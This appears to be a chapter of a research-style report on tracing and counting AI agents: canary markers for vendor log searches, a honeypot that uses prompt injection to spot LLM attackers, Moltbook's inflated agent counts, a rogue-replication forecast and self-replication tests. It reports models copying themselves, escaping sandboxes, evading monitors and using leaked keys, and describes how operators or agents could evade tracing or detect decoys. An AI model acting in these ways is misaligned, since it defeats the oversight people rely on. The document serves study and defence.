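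Planting more markers than the detection rule requires makes the search harder to defeat by rewording. *Canary-Based Attribution of AI Agents under Paraphrasing Attacks*, a small anonymous study, tested this on 200 synthetic chats with a simple keyword detector. When the rule required two matches, planting three markers instead of two raised detection after rewording from 47.5% to 78.5%. There were no false matches among 200 unmarked chats, but with so few chats, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

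An operator who knows all 28 web markers still doesn't know which ones the authority planted. To defeat a rule that requires five of seven planted markers, the operator has to remove at least three of them. Removing eight of the 28 at random would succeed about 31% of the time, and removing 12 about 67%.

### Tests on chats, web pages and hacking agents

In the messaging tests, a small language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, wrote both sides of the conversations, and no real agents took part. The conversations covered 21 harmless scenarios, such as customer support, and 21 harmful ones, such as scams. When nobody reworded the text, searching for exact codes found nearly every marked conversation and flagged almost no unmarked ones.

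Many agents simplify a page before the model sees it, which can remove a code even if the operator isn't trying to hide. For the web tests, the researchers tried seven ways of simplifying 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each code in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time even under the harshest method, in which a language model extracts the content. Codes in hidden parts of the page often disappeared.

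Only the hacking tests used a working agent. It ran on another small model, Qwen 3.5-9B, and tried to break into 15 practice websites and retrieve a secret string from each.

These are the results for semantic markers. The first two rows come from the paper's first version and the third from its latest:

| Test | Planted, required | Detected, text unchanged | Detected, text rewritten | False matches |
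|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20, 7 | About 100% | Over 97%, with simple rewording | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5, 3 | About 100% | 82%, when the rewriting model knew the list | Close to 0%, in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking | 7, 5 | 100% | 97% without the list, 84% with it | 3.8% |

Longer texts are harder to search because they contain more markers by chance. In forum threads, the researchers had to require 13 of 20 markers to keep false matches at about 1%, and at that threshold they detected about 73% of the marked threads. The figures for hacking may also make the detector look somewhat better than it is, since the researchers acknowledge that they chose its sensitivity after seeing the results.

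The hacking tests provide the best evidence that agents perform worse when they hide by filtering out the codes. A filter that removed exact codes from the agent's input cut its success rate from 51% (23 of 45 attempts) to 9% (four of 45). A privacy filter that removed identifiers, but wasn't designed for this scheme, still reduced it to 27%. With either filter, at least 80% of the codes on the pages that held the solution reached the model, compared with at most 62% of the codes on the sites' landing pages.

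The practice websites may exaggerate how much filtering out codes hurts an agent's performance. Their clues and solutions often look like random strings, so a filter that targets codes will easily destroy them too. An agent that sends scam messages depends much less on such strings.

The evidence that removing semantic markers hurts the agent's performance is much weaker. With five markers planted, the agent solved 21% of the puzzles when nothing was rewritten, 18% after rewording without the list and 25% after rewriting with it. Each figure comes from 28 sessions, so the differences may be due to chance.

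An operator could also try to avoid marked pages instead of rewriting them, and judging by the paper's figures, this might work. At a stricter setting of the detector, at least 90% of the hacking sessions with seven planted markers appeared to contain five or more of the 28, compared with 4.7% of unmarked sessions. An operator with the same detector could therefore abandon most marked sites while giving up fewer than one in 20 unmarked ones. The researchers released the detectors from the paper's first version, so an operator wouldn't have to build one from scratch. The authority could make marked pages harder to spot by planting fewer markers, but that would also make the session harder for the vendor to detect.

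### The cost of searching the logs

The vendor has to search only the sessions that were active when the agent read the marker, so the work depends on the number of those sessions rather than the size of the vendor's whole archive.

Finding exact codes takes little compute. For the paper's first version, the researchers searched collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions. Comparing tokens, the numbered pieces of words that models process, was about twice as fast as comparing characters. According to the paper, a real vendor has millions of concurrent sessions, so its search would be far larger than this test, although a vendor can divide the search among many machines.

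For semantic markers, the vendor has to run a classifier on every session in the window. The classifier can use the text or the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it reads. The first version's messaging detector used 6,656 of these numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, a session of 100,000 tokens would take about 1.3 gigabytes. To reuse the activations, the vendor would have to store them for every session, at least briefly, because it can't know in advance which sessions an authority will ask about.

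### Reaching the agent and its operator

The authority has to reach the agent while it is active. This is easy if the agent is already exchanging messages with someone. Otherwise the authority has to predict where the agent will go next. The agent may keep returning to the same page, work through a list such as a company's employees, or choose targets of a recognisable type. The authority can then plant a file where it expects the agent to go, and the file sends an alert when the agent opens it.

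Companies such as Thinkst already sell decoys, such as a planted key to a cloud account, that reveal an intruder is present but not whose account is behind it. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) argues that AI agents are at least as likely as human intruders to take this bait because they pursue their objectives so persistently. Chocron and colleagues did not fully test planting markers for agents whose next step was uncertain.

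The agent's visit to the Medicare statistics portal went unnoticed for weeks, so planting a marker would have come too late. But text that an agent has already read can serve as a marker if it is unusual enough. An investigator could have asked vendors to search their logs, if they still had them, for one of the portal's internal file names.

The scheme works only if vendors keep the text of each call for some time and can link it to an account. If a vendor has promised certain customers not to store their text, it can't trace their agents this way. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common, signed format for records of agents' sessions. This could help investigators combine records from several vendors and check that nobody has altered them, but it would not oblige anyone to keep records.

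When an operator runs a model privately, no vendor has a log to search. The researchers exclude this case and include open-weight models only when a company hosts them for others. Operators can therefore avoid tracing by running a model themselves, but they would have to buy or rent the hardware and might have to use a weaker model.

A matching account may not belong to the agent's operator. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes attackers who used stolen API keys, and a search for a marker would have led to the keys' owners. If the agent is a commercial product, the account may belong to the product's maker, which would have to search its own records for the customer.

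The matplotlib case would have suited the scheme fairly well. After the attack on Shambaugh, the agent stayed active on GitHub while its operator was unknown. GitHub's abuse team could have put a code in a comment that the agent was likely to read. The agent used models from several vendors, so GitHub would have had to ask all of them, but a single match could have identified an account. The vendor's log might also have contained messages from the operator. Those would have been much better evidence of whether anyone ordered the attack than the activity pattern Shambaugh had to rely on.

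### Who may ask for a search

Chocron and colleagues propose that the vendor accept search requests only from accountable organisations, such as law enforcement agencies, platforms' abuse teams and infrastructure providers. If anyone could request a search, a company could use one to unmask a critic whose agent had done no harm. The vendor would also check that each request has a legitimate basis, limit how many it accepts, record requests for later audit, and review each case before identifying anyone.

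An authorised body could misuse the scheme too. A government could submit a passage from a leaked document and ask which accounts had shown that document to a model. The vendor would have to keep the request secret from the operator, so a journalist who had used a model to summarise the document would have no chance to object.

A search for an exact code reveals little about other customers, because their sessions don't match. A semantic search is more intrusive, since the vendor has to classify what every customer's agents have been reading. The paper's list of web markers includes medical, religious and gambling pages. A vendor that searched for these would learn which customers' agents had visited them, and would need a rule for deleting the results.

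The researchers did not test the scheme on a vendor's real logs or report that any vendor had adopted it. Vendors would have to run the searches and risk exposing an innocent customer. They might still find the scheme useful, because both Anthropic and OpenAI have had to rely on outsiders to learn about some of the harm done with their models. But the scheme would achieve little if only one vendor took part, because the authority usually doesn't know which vendor to ask, and operators who wanted to avoid tracing could move to a vendor that refused.

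## Two attempts to count agents: a decoy server and a social network

Chocron and colleagues plant text to trace an agent that somebody has already noticed. Planted text can also expose agents that nobody was looking for, so researchers can use it to count them. Reworr and Volkov tried this at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, and reported the results in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). They set up a honeypot, a decoy server left open to attack so that researchers can watch the attackers, and found almost no agents. Fifteen months later, the social network Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents. Neither count is a good estimate of how many agents were active on the internet.

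### How the decoy recognises a language model

The decoy was a server that accepted logins over SSH, the usual way to control a remote computer from a command line. Automated programs constantly search the internet for weak SSH servers. To attract more visitors, the researchers placed the decoy at 10 IP addresses in several countries and gave it sensitive-looking names, such as gov-defense-dev.il. They also got it listed in Shodan and Censys, two search engines that hackers use to find exposed machines.

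The researchers used a technique called prompt injection, hiding instructions for language models in the server's welcome message, the output of ordinary commands and some of its files. One instruction, written as an important message from the person who had given the model its task, was to type "cat8193" before doing anything else. Another mentioned a secret command whose key was the name of the first US president. An ordinary script ignores these instructions and runs its list of commands, but a language model reads everything on the screen and may follow them.

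If a visitor obeyed the first request, the server sent a second one for a poem about the visitor's original purpose there, which the researchers hoped would reveal its instructions. They put this request second because agents in their own tests complied less often when asked to reveal their instructions.

A person at a keyboard could also follow the planted text, so the researchers measured how quickly each answer came:

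| Visitor | Follows the planted instruction | Answers within about 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary script | No | Usually |
| Person | Possibly | Rarely |
| AI agent | Often | Usually |

About 96% of all interactions with the decoy took place within 1.5 seconds, so a fast answer rules out a person but not a script. The method also needs the second sign to tell an agent from a script.

### Six agents, then 14

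In its first few weeks in 2024, the decoy recorded 813,202 attempts, and six of them looked like the work of agents. By December 2025 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed these totals:

| Date of count | All attempts | Potential agents (followed the instruction) | Confirmed agents (also answered quickly) | Potential agents per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
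| October 2024 | 813,202 | 6 | Not reported | 7.4 |
| December 2025 | 16,629,593 | 14 | 3 | 0.8 |

The rate fell by almost 90% while agents became much more capable. But the rate also depends on how many ordinary scripts visit, and a single address made more than 156,000 of the attempts, so the drop doesn't mean that attackers lost interest in agents.

The 14 "agents" on the dashboard are attempts from seven IP addresses, and three of those addresses made ten of the attempts. Two of the three addresses are nearly identical, so the same operator may have used both. None of the three produced a confirmed agent. "Confirmed" is too strong a word, because a person could have used a program that passed the text to a language model and returned its answer. Someone who had read about the project could also have sent an agent to try it out.

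The first result is good evidence that in 2024 hardly anyone was using agents to attack SSH servers found by scanning. Missed detections are also unlikely to explain the later total. If agents had made just 1% of the 16.6 million attempts, the decoy would have had to catch only about one in 12,000 of theirs. But the count ends in December 2025, and free software has since made attacks like GTG-1002's easier to set up.

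### Agents the decoy could not register

The decoy can record only agents that connect to it. GTG-1002's operators picked their targets, and OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face for information about a particular test, so neither had any reason to visit an unknown weak server. A personal agent such as Muse has no reason to log in to a stranger's server, so the count doesn't measure how many harmless agents there are.

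Reworr and Volkov add that the decoy can't detect attackers who use AI for one narrow job, such as finding flaws in a program faster. They planned to extend it to websites, databases, email and social media. *Proof Over Prediction*, by the security company Zenity, reports that other decoys, which imitate exposed AI services, recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. Zenity says attackers hijack such services to run autonomous agents against other targets. Attackers can't use an SSH server this way if it offers no language model.

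The decoy may miss some agents that reach it. A model that has learned not to follow instructions from strangers will ignore the planted text, and the decoy will then classify it as a script. Better protection against prompt injection could therefore lower the count even if the number of agents rose. An agent that follows the planted text but takes several seconds, because its model is slow or its operator has added a delay, counts as a potential agent but not a confirmed one.

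Agents can also learn to recognise decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites tests in which Rouxii, an AI program for testing security, correctly identified freely available honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the telltale signs, and in 19% when it didn't. The decoy server was a modified version of Cowrie, a freely available honeypot. An agent that leaves at the first sign of a decoy may never read the planted text.

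The three confirmed agents are therefore at best a lower bound on attempts by agents against one group of SSH servers. Multiplying them by the number of such servers on the internet wouldn't give a valid estimate of the total, because the researchers set up theirs to be easy to find and tempting.

### Moltbook's 1.5 million agents

Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit, opened on 28 January 2026. Only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, while people watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the program that Andrew used to book his fitness classes. Posts about machine consciousness and a lobster-themed religion made the site famous within days, and it soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents.

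On 31 January the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Moltbook did not limit how many accounts someone could register and had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. A person could post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

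An average of 88 per owner is a poor guide to the typical owner. According to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*, the security researcher Gal Nagli wrote that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single OpenClaw agent. If all of them remained in the register, they made up a third of the advertised total, and the other owners averaged about 59.

Even that could be too high. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human operator as optional. In mid-2026 Moltbook's homepage listed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which only 206,839 (7%) had a verified human owner. If the proportion was similar in January, most of the 1.5 million accounts had no known owner, and the 17,000 owners may each have had only a few agents. Wiz showed that the advertised number meant very little, but not how many people were running the accounts.

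The number of agents Moltbook claimed kept growing. It had reached roughly 2.8 million (TechRadar, *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*) by the time Meta agreed to buy the site on 10 March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026). *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed more than four million posts and 19 million comments and found about 185,000 active agents behind them, less than 7% of the number Moltbook claimed in March.

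Some researchers nevertheless accepted the register's count. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a society of over two million registered agents with "no human users in the interaction loop". *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026), however, warns that one person may control several agents and that people may imitate agents.

### Using post times to find human involvement

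Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate posts that agents made on their own from posts that people had prompted. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, which Moltbook's instructions set at four hours or more. The agent then checks the site and decides whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by a person would post at irregular times.

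Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which compares the spread of the gaps between an account's posts with their average length:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps / average gap

Suppose one account posts five times, with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours. Its average gap is 4.25 hours and its coefficient of variation is about 0.1. Another account, with gaps of 30 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and 15 hours, has the same average but a coefficient of about 1.9. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

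The study collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts during Moltbook's first two weeks. It classified only accounts with at least five posts:

| Timing of posts | Li's reading | Accounts | Share of classified accounts | Share of all accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Mixed (0.5 to 1) | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
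| Irregular (above 1) | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Fewer than five posts | None | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. Three themes (consciousness, the lobster religion and cryptocurrency) began with irregular accounts, and hostility to humans began with a mixed one. Li could not classify the first accounts for the other two themes from when they posted. Li concludes that the famous posts were mostly human-driven, partly because none of the six themes began with an account classified as regular.

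That last fact is weak evidence. Only 15.3% of the accounts Li classified were regular, so four accounts picked at random would include no regular ones about half the time.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* also found that many popular posts about the site were fake. According to the article, the volume of posts suggests that bots did write much of Moltbook, but it can be impossible to tell whether a bot wrote any single post.

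### Why regular posting is weak evidence of autonomy

An agent checks the site on a timer but decides at each check whether to post. An agent that wakes every four hours might post four times in a row, find nothing worth saying at the next six checks and then post again. Its gaps are 4, 4, 4 and 28 hours, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.04. Li's method would label it human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

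The accounts that Li calls autonomous don't fit the four-hour timer very well either. Half of them posted at least 11.3 times a day, but an agent that wakes every four hours has only six chances a day. It could publish several posts each time, but the gaps between posts would then alternate between very short and very long. Many of these accounts probably ran on a faster schedule, and some may have been simple scripts without a language model. *Manufactured Authenticity* (2026), which adapts the method to online markets, accordingly treats regular timing only as "consistent" with automation.

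Li checked the method mainly against an unplanned outage in early February, when Moltbook went offline because of the security hole and reset every agent's login key. Owners then had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li infers that people had returned first and that the method had therefore identified them correctly.

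However, the paper contradicts this elsewhere, saying that regular agents resumed posting before human operators did and made up 47.9% of active accounts in the first few days. Since every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, an early return may show only that the owner was paying attention. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods section are about 68 hours apart.

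Li acknowledges having no posts of known origin to test the method on. Promotional wording and the owners' profiles were not significantly related to timing, so Li couldn't use them to confirm the method. A better test would use accounts whose owners record every prompt they give. The Network Contagion Research Institute had examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called authorship on Moltbook "fundamentally ambiguous". Li's results don't overturn that judgement.

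It may also be wrong to divide posts into human and autonomous ones. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent may post on schedule without being prompted and still say exactly what its owner wanted. Li's label "autonomous" can therefore mean at most that nobody prompted the agent at that moment.

Moltbook has since introduced a test to keep people out. The test is a puzzle in garbled text that a language model can read faster than a person, so like Palisade's decoy it relies on comprehension and speed. It can wrongly admit people and wrongly reject agents. *When Agents Talk* reports that people got around agent verification to run spam campaigns. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days, almost half of them within five seconds of the previous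 one. The account was very likely automated, but Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing the test.

### Why the two errors don't cancel out

Palisade's decoy missed agents, while Moltbook's register included accounts that may not have been separate agents, or agents at all. The true number need not lie between the two counts, because they cover different populations. Most of Moltbook's agents had no reason to break into an SSH server. The register missed agents too, since most agents on the internet had no reason to join Moltbook. Its total of 1.5 million was therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of agents in the world.

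To reduce the error in its count, Palisade could regularly send agents of known types to its decoy and measure what share it detects. If it detected one in ten, the three confirmed attempts would suggest about 30 in total. Moltbook could reduce its error by drawing a random sample of accounts and asking each owner to show the agent's logs. If 50 of 1,000 accounts had their own agent, that would suggest about 75,000 such accounts in a register of 1.5 million. Neither method would count agents that never came to the server or the site.

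### What to count as one agent

Even with perfect records, the number of agents depends on what counts as one. Moltbook's figures from its first two weeks show how much the choice matters:

| Unit | What it means | Number on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Registered account | A name in the site's register | 1.5 million |
| Active account | An account whose posts or comments Li collected | 55,932 |
| Running instance | One copy of an agent's program, with its own memory and instructions | Unknown |
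| Session | One period of activity, from waking to going idle | Unknown |
| Operator | A person or organisation that deploys agents | About 17,000 on record, possibly more |

In Nagli's experiment, one operator running one instance created 500,000 accounts. Counting instances would have given one agent. Counting operators in the attack on Hugging Face would also have given one, but METR found that about 700 agents took part.

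Counting sessions can increase the total again. If each of Li's 1,510 regular accounts belonged to an agent that woke every four hours for two weeks, there would have been 126,840 sessions. A company that counted sessions could report 84 times as many "agents" as one that counted instances. Counting web requests inflates the total further.

It can also be hard to tell whether several accounts have the same operator. Four Moltbook accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those Li initially collected, and almost all of them on one day. When two of these accounts commented on the same post, the second usually followed within seconds. Li infers that one person controlled all four, but concedes that their comments were more varied than usual, which could also point to several operators.

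The best unit to count depends on what the overseer wants to do. A website can block accounts, while a vendor that searches its logs for planted text has to search sessions. Stopping a swarm of agents requires knowing how many instances are running and where. To hold a person responsible, an investigator has to identify the operator.

None of these counts measures what the agents did. Most of the accounts in Li's study posted fewer than five times in two weeks, but each counts as much as the busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which posted 6,384 times in 15 days.

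Anyone forecasting the number of agents also has to specify what they are counting. A prediction that Moltbook would have 100,000 agents within a week would have been right if it meant registered accounts, but wrong if it meant owners on record.

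## A forecast of 100,000 rogue agents and the record so far

In *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, Ånestrand (2025), who writes a blog about forecasting AI, imagined about 100,000 running instances of rogue AI in November 2026 and about a million early the next year. Rogue AIs here are systems that copy themselves and operate without human oversight. November 2026 has passed, and no public report appears to have confirmed a self-sustaining population of agents. But the lack of reports sets only a loose limit on how many there are, because a population could go unrecognised.

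The forecast is a scenario, a detailed story of how events might unfold. It branches off in mid-2026 from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A scenario follows a single path, so the figure of 100,000 has no range or probability attached. In *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, Ånestrand describes his plan to write scenarios, wait a few months, see what comes true and improve his method. A wrong count would help him improve it, and wouldn't show that he had been confident in the number.

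### How the scenario reaches 100,000

In the scenario, an AI company in early 2026 develops the first model that can copy itself across the cloud. The wave starts about six months later, when somebody releases a capable enough model that anyone can download. Some people run it with too few safeguards. Others deliberately send out copies with some starting cryptocurrency and instructions to multiply. The copies earn money, legally or illegally, and spend most of it on computing power for further copies.

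Such a population grows only if its members earn more than they cost to run. In a simplified form:

agents next month = agents this month × (earnings per agent / running cost per agent) × share that escape shutdown

Suppose an agent costs $1,000 a month to run. If it earns $1,000, it can only keep itself running. If it earns $2,000, it can also pay for a copy, and the population doubles every month. If cloud companies and the police then shut down half of the agents each month, the population stops growing. These figures are invented. The formula also assumes that agents spend everything they earn on computing, but many in the scenario send some of it to the people who launched them.

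If the scenario starts with 100 agents in early July, they would have to double about every two weeks to reach 100,000 by mid-November. They would then have to double only every six or seven weeks to reach a million by April 2027. Ånestrand expects the population to approach "saturation", where shortages and other bottlenecks make further growth difficult. In a reply to a reader, Ånestrand put the ceiling at a few million, because the more capable model that takes over in 2027 would be too large for more copies to run.

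He also divides the 100,000 by purpose:

| Purpose | Share | Agents | Ånestrand's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | 70% | 70,000 | People give them starting funds, and a single focus on money pays for more copies |
| Cyberwarfare | 20% | 20,000 | States supply the resources and can hide which country is responsible |
| Mixed goals, from helping people to spreading a message | 7% | 7,000 | People send agents out with all sorts of instructions |
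| Destruction | 3% | 3,000 | Some people launch them out of curiosity or malice, but defenders concentrate on shutting them down |

Many of the agents that earn money still follow instructions and pay into their launchers' accounts, but Ånestrand calls them rogue because nobody can control them any more. An investigator who traced one to its launcher might well record it as a criminal's tool, and it would then be missing from any count of rogue agents.

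Nobody had observed a population like this in 2025, so its growth rate and the four shares had to be judgements. The total is very sensitive to them. If the agents had doubled every four weeks instead of every two, the same 100 would have become about 3,000 by mid-November.

### Whether authorities could shut such agents down

METR, which later examined the attack on Hugging Face, described a similar threat in 2024. In it, agents obtain a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), earn money through activities such as email scams, and spend it on computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to these agents growing into a large population. It thought they could spread across many hidden groups of computers, and that authorities would probably miss most of these groups if the agents competently used known methods for staying anonymous.

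That condition is hard to meet. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face left stolen files in public view. But a population of agents remains a problem until it loses nearly all its members. If authorities removed 90% of a population of 100,000 that doubles every two weeks, the remaining 10,000 would grow back to 100,000 in under seven weeks.

METR nevertheless gave this threat lower priority than others, and there is a good case for that. Anyone who can download a capable model can already misuse it, so agents that copy themselves add a new danger only where they can do something that people with the same model can't. They would also tend to run weaker models than the leading companies do. Ånestrand expects them to lag by a few months because downloadable models do. The companies' own agents run the best models with far more computing power, and in 2026 they broke into outside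 systems without having to copy themselves.

### Replication in contained experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the tools to operate a computer and told them to copy themselves. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that Meta's model produced a working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. The models dealt with missing files and software conflicts on their own, in some cases by restarting the machine, but they were following instructions and running on the researchers' computers.

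In a later study, the Fudan team tested 32 models with less direct prompts, such as "prevent yourself from being killed", and 11 copied themselves, according to Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026). Such a prompt lets the model choose the method but still gives it a motive to copy itself.

Anthropic published the most detailed test, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), on 12 October 2026. It tested whether small models could spread across cheap household devices instead of powerful servers. A replicator has to find a device, gain the right to run programs on it, transfer the model, get it running and start again from there.

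The researchers tested parts of this separately. A small model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* adds that the researchers split a larger model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 500-token reply, or a few paragraphs, would take about 21 minutes.

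To test the whole sequence, the researchers used eight simulated Android devices with an open debugging port that required no password. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used for its forensic work, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. It has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device instead of copying itself. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

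Only models too big for the devices can therefore finish the job. Zhou and Freeman expect this to change soon. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026, and small replicators may be possible soon afterwards.

Outside experts were more cautious. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, published at the end of October, Chris Canal, whose company evaluates AI models, says he would have expected to start worrying in the summer of 2027. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, expects to see self-replicating models but finds the term misleading here, because a model split across many boxes doesn't spread like a worm. He also points out that the break-in was trivial. That is a fair criticism of the demonstration, but Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí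 virus* reports that some cheap TV boxes leave the factory with this port open, and that criminals had already built a large botnet, Kimwolf, out of similar devices.

Centrum.cz also reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet about the size of Kimwolf could hold roughly 133,000 copies of a model, a third more than Ånestrand's total for November. Their combined computing power would equal at most about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is less than a company with a few racks of servers has. So even if a forecast of 100,000 agents were exactly right, the agents might be able to do very little, or a great deal if each had a proper server.

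### A fleet on Tencent's cloud

None of these experiments released a model onto the internet. In October 2026, however, a group of outsiders calling themselves Swarmchasers found an unexplained fleet of agents there. Most of the group had met at a hackathon in San Francisco.

The agents were running on Tencent's cloud and trying to get data from Amap, Alibaba's map service. One of their questions was which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Xataka's *Han pillado a una flota de agentes de IA rebeldes campando* counts more than 2,600 attempts between 28 September and 8 October. Amap blocks bots, so the agents used the browser of a public service for inspecting suspicious links. When that wasn't enough, they tried to capture security tokens, reach Alibaba's internal test servers and use access keys that other people had left exposed online. Most attempts failed, but one leaked key returned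 real data about places. The researchers found no evidence that the agents had entered a private system.

When the researchers noticed that the agents were reading a draft of their report, they hid text in it advertising a data service, and the agents wrote to them for about a day. One described itself as an automated research agent. Several said they were Claude, which the researchers think is probably wrong. The researchers couldn't tell from the conversation who was running the agents. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* reports that Tencent confirmed the activity came from evaluations of third-party models.

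The fleet therefore had an operator, who could presumably switch it off, and nothing suggests that the agents copied themselves or paid for their own servers. Press reports called the agents rogue in a different sense. Rowan Howard-Jones, one of the researchers, told Mint that by "rogue" she means, roughly, an agent that acts outside the bounds of its task. Andrew's gym agent would count as rogue under her definition but not under Ånestrand's.

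The same is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran on OpenAI's computers until OpenAI stopped them. Set beside the scenario, the public record looks like this:

| In the scenario | In the public record to early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| In early 2026 a company has a model that can copy itself across the cloud | Models have copied themselves in contained tests, but didn't have to earn the money to keep going |
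| In mid-2026 the release of an open model starts a wave | GLM-5.2, an open model, was in use by July and can complete a simplified version of the task; nobody has confirmed a wave |
| In November about 100,000 instances are running | Nobody has confirmed a self-sustaining population of any size |

Anthropic's results don't rule out the scenario's agents, because those agents rent servers and so wouldn't have to fit on a TV box. They would need to earn enough to pay for the servers every month without losing their accounts, which neither the Fudan team nor Anthropic tested.

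### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) wrote in *Scoop*, an Axios report of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. That number is close to Ånestrand's, and Mills's unnamed sources said the total could grow much larger.

An incident in this count is a case where one of the companies' most advanced models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a guardrail, escaping a sandbox, setting up a message board, hijacking a website or trying to avoid a monitor. The count includes failed attempts. It also combines real use with internal tests, in some of which the companies were trying to make the model misbehave. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026) attributes the incidents to internal safety testing, but Mills says they also happened in the real world.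 Neither gives the proportion that came from testing.

Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but the investigations were still going on, so it was unclear whether these incidents were harmless.

The number depends heavily on how much testing the companies do. Mills reports that they carry out at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. In one set of tests, where escaping the sandbox was the only way to complete the task, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. If a company's models misbehaved at that rate over a million runs, it would record 15,000 incidents. Over two million runs it would record 30,000, although the models would be no worse. The rate in ordinary runs is probably lower, so these figures only illustrate how a small percentage can produce many incidents.

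The number of incidents also doesn't show how many agents were involved. One agent that bypasses a guardrail, posts on a message board and probes a website might count as three incidents, while the whole attack on Hugging Face might count as one. These agents ran on models that OpenAI and Anthropic controlled, so the report is not evidence that Ånestrand's self-sustaining population exists.

### Why effects do not reveal numbers

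If there were thousands of destructive agents, one would expect to see some of the damage. How much of it anyone would recognise depends on four quantities:

expected recognised events = agents × harmful acts per agent × chance that an act is noticed × chance that a noticed act is recognised as an agent's

Suppose each of Ånestrand's 3,000 destructive agents does one harmful act a month, victims notice 5% of these acts, and investigators recognise 10% of the noticed ones as the work of an agent. These rates are only illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

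3,000 × 1 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 15 recognised events a month

Now suppose there are only 300 agents, but investigators recognise every act that a victim notices:

300 × 1 × 0.05 × 1 = 15 recognised events a month

Someone who knew only that there had been 15 events couldn't tell these two worlds apart. Likewise, if recognised events doubled from one year to the next, there might be twice as many agents, or investigators might have become twice as good at recognising such events.

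A month without any recognised events does provide some information. If the events are independent of one another and λ is the number expected in a month, the chance of seeing none is

P(no events) = e^(−λ)

When λ is 3, this chance is 5%. After a month with no events, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the expected number was no more than about 3. To turn this into a limit on the number of agents, one has to divide it by the other three quantities, which nobody knows:

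| Harmful acts per agent per month | Noticed | Recognised | Largest number of agents that fits a quiet month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100% | 60 |
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 600 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 1% | 60,000 |

At the rates in the middle row, 3,000 destructive agents would have about a one in three million chance of producing a quiet month, so one quiet month would be enough to reject Ånestrand's figure. At the rates in the bottom row, they would produce a quiet month 86% of the time, so a quiet month would be almost no evidence against his figure.

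The limits are probably looser than the table suggests, because recognised events are unlikely to be independent. Investigators recognise none of a swarm's break-ins until they know its traces, and then they may connect dozens of old ones with it in a week. Months with no recognised events are therefore more common than the formula implies, even if the average number of events is the same.

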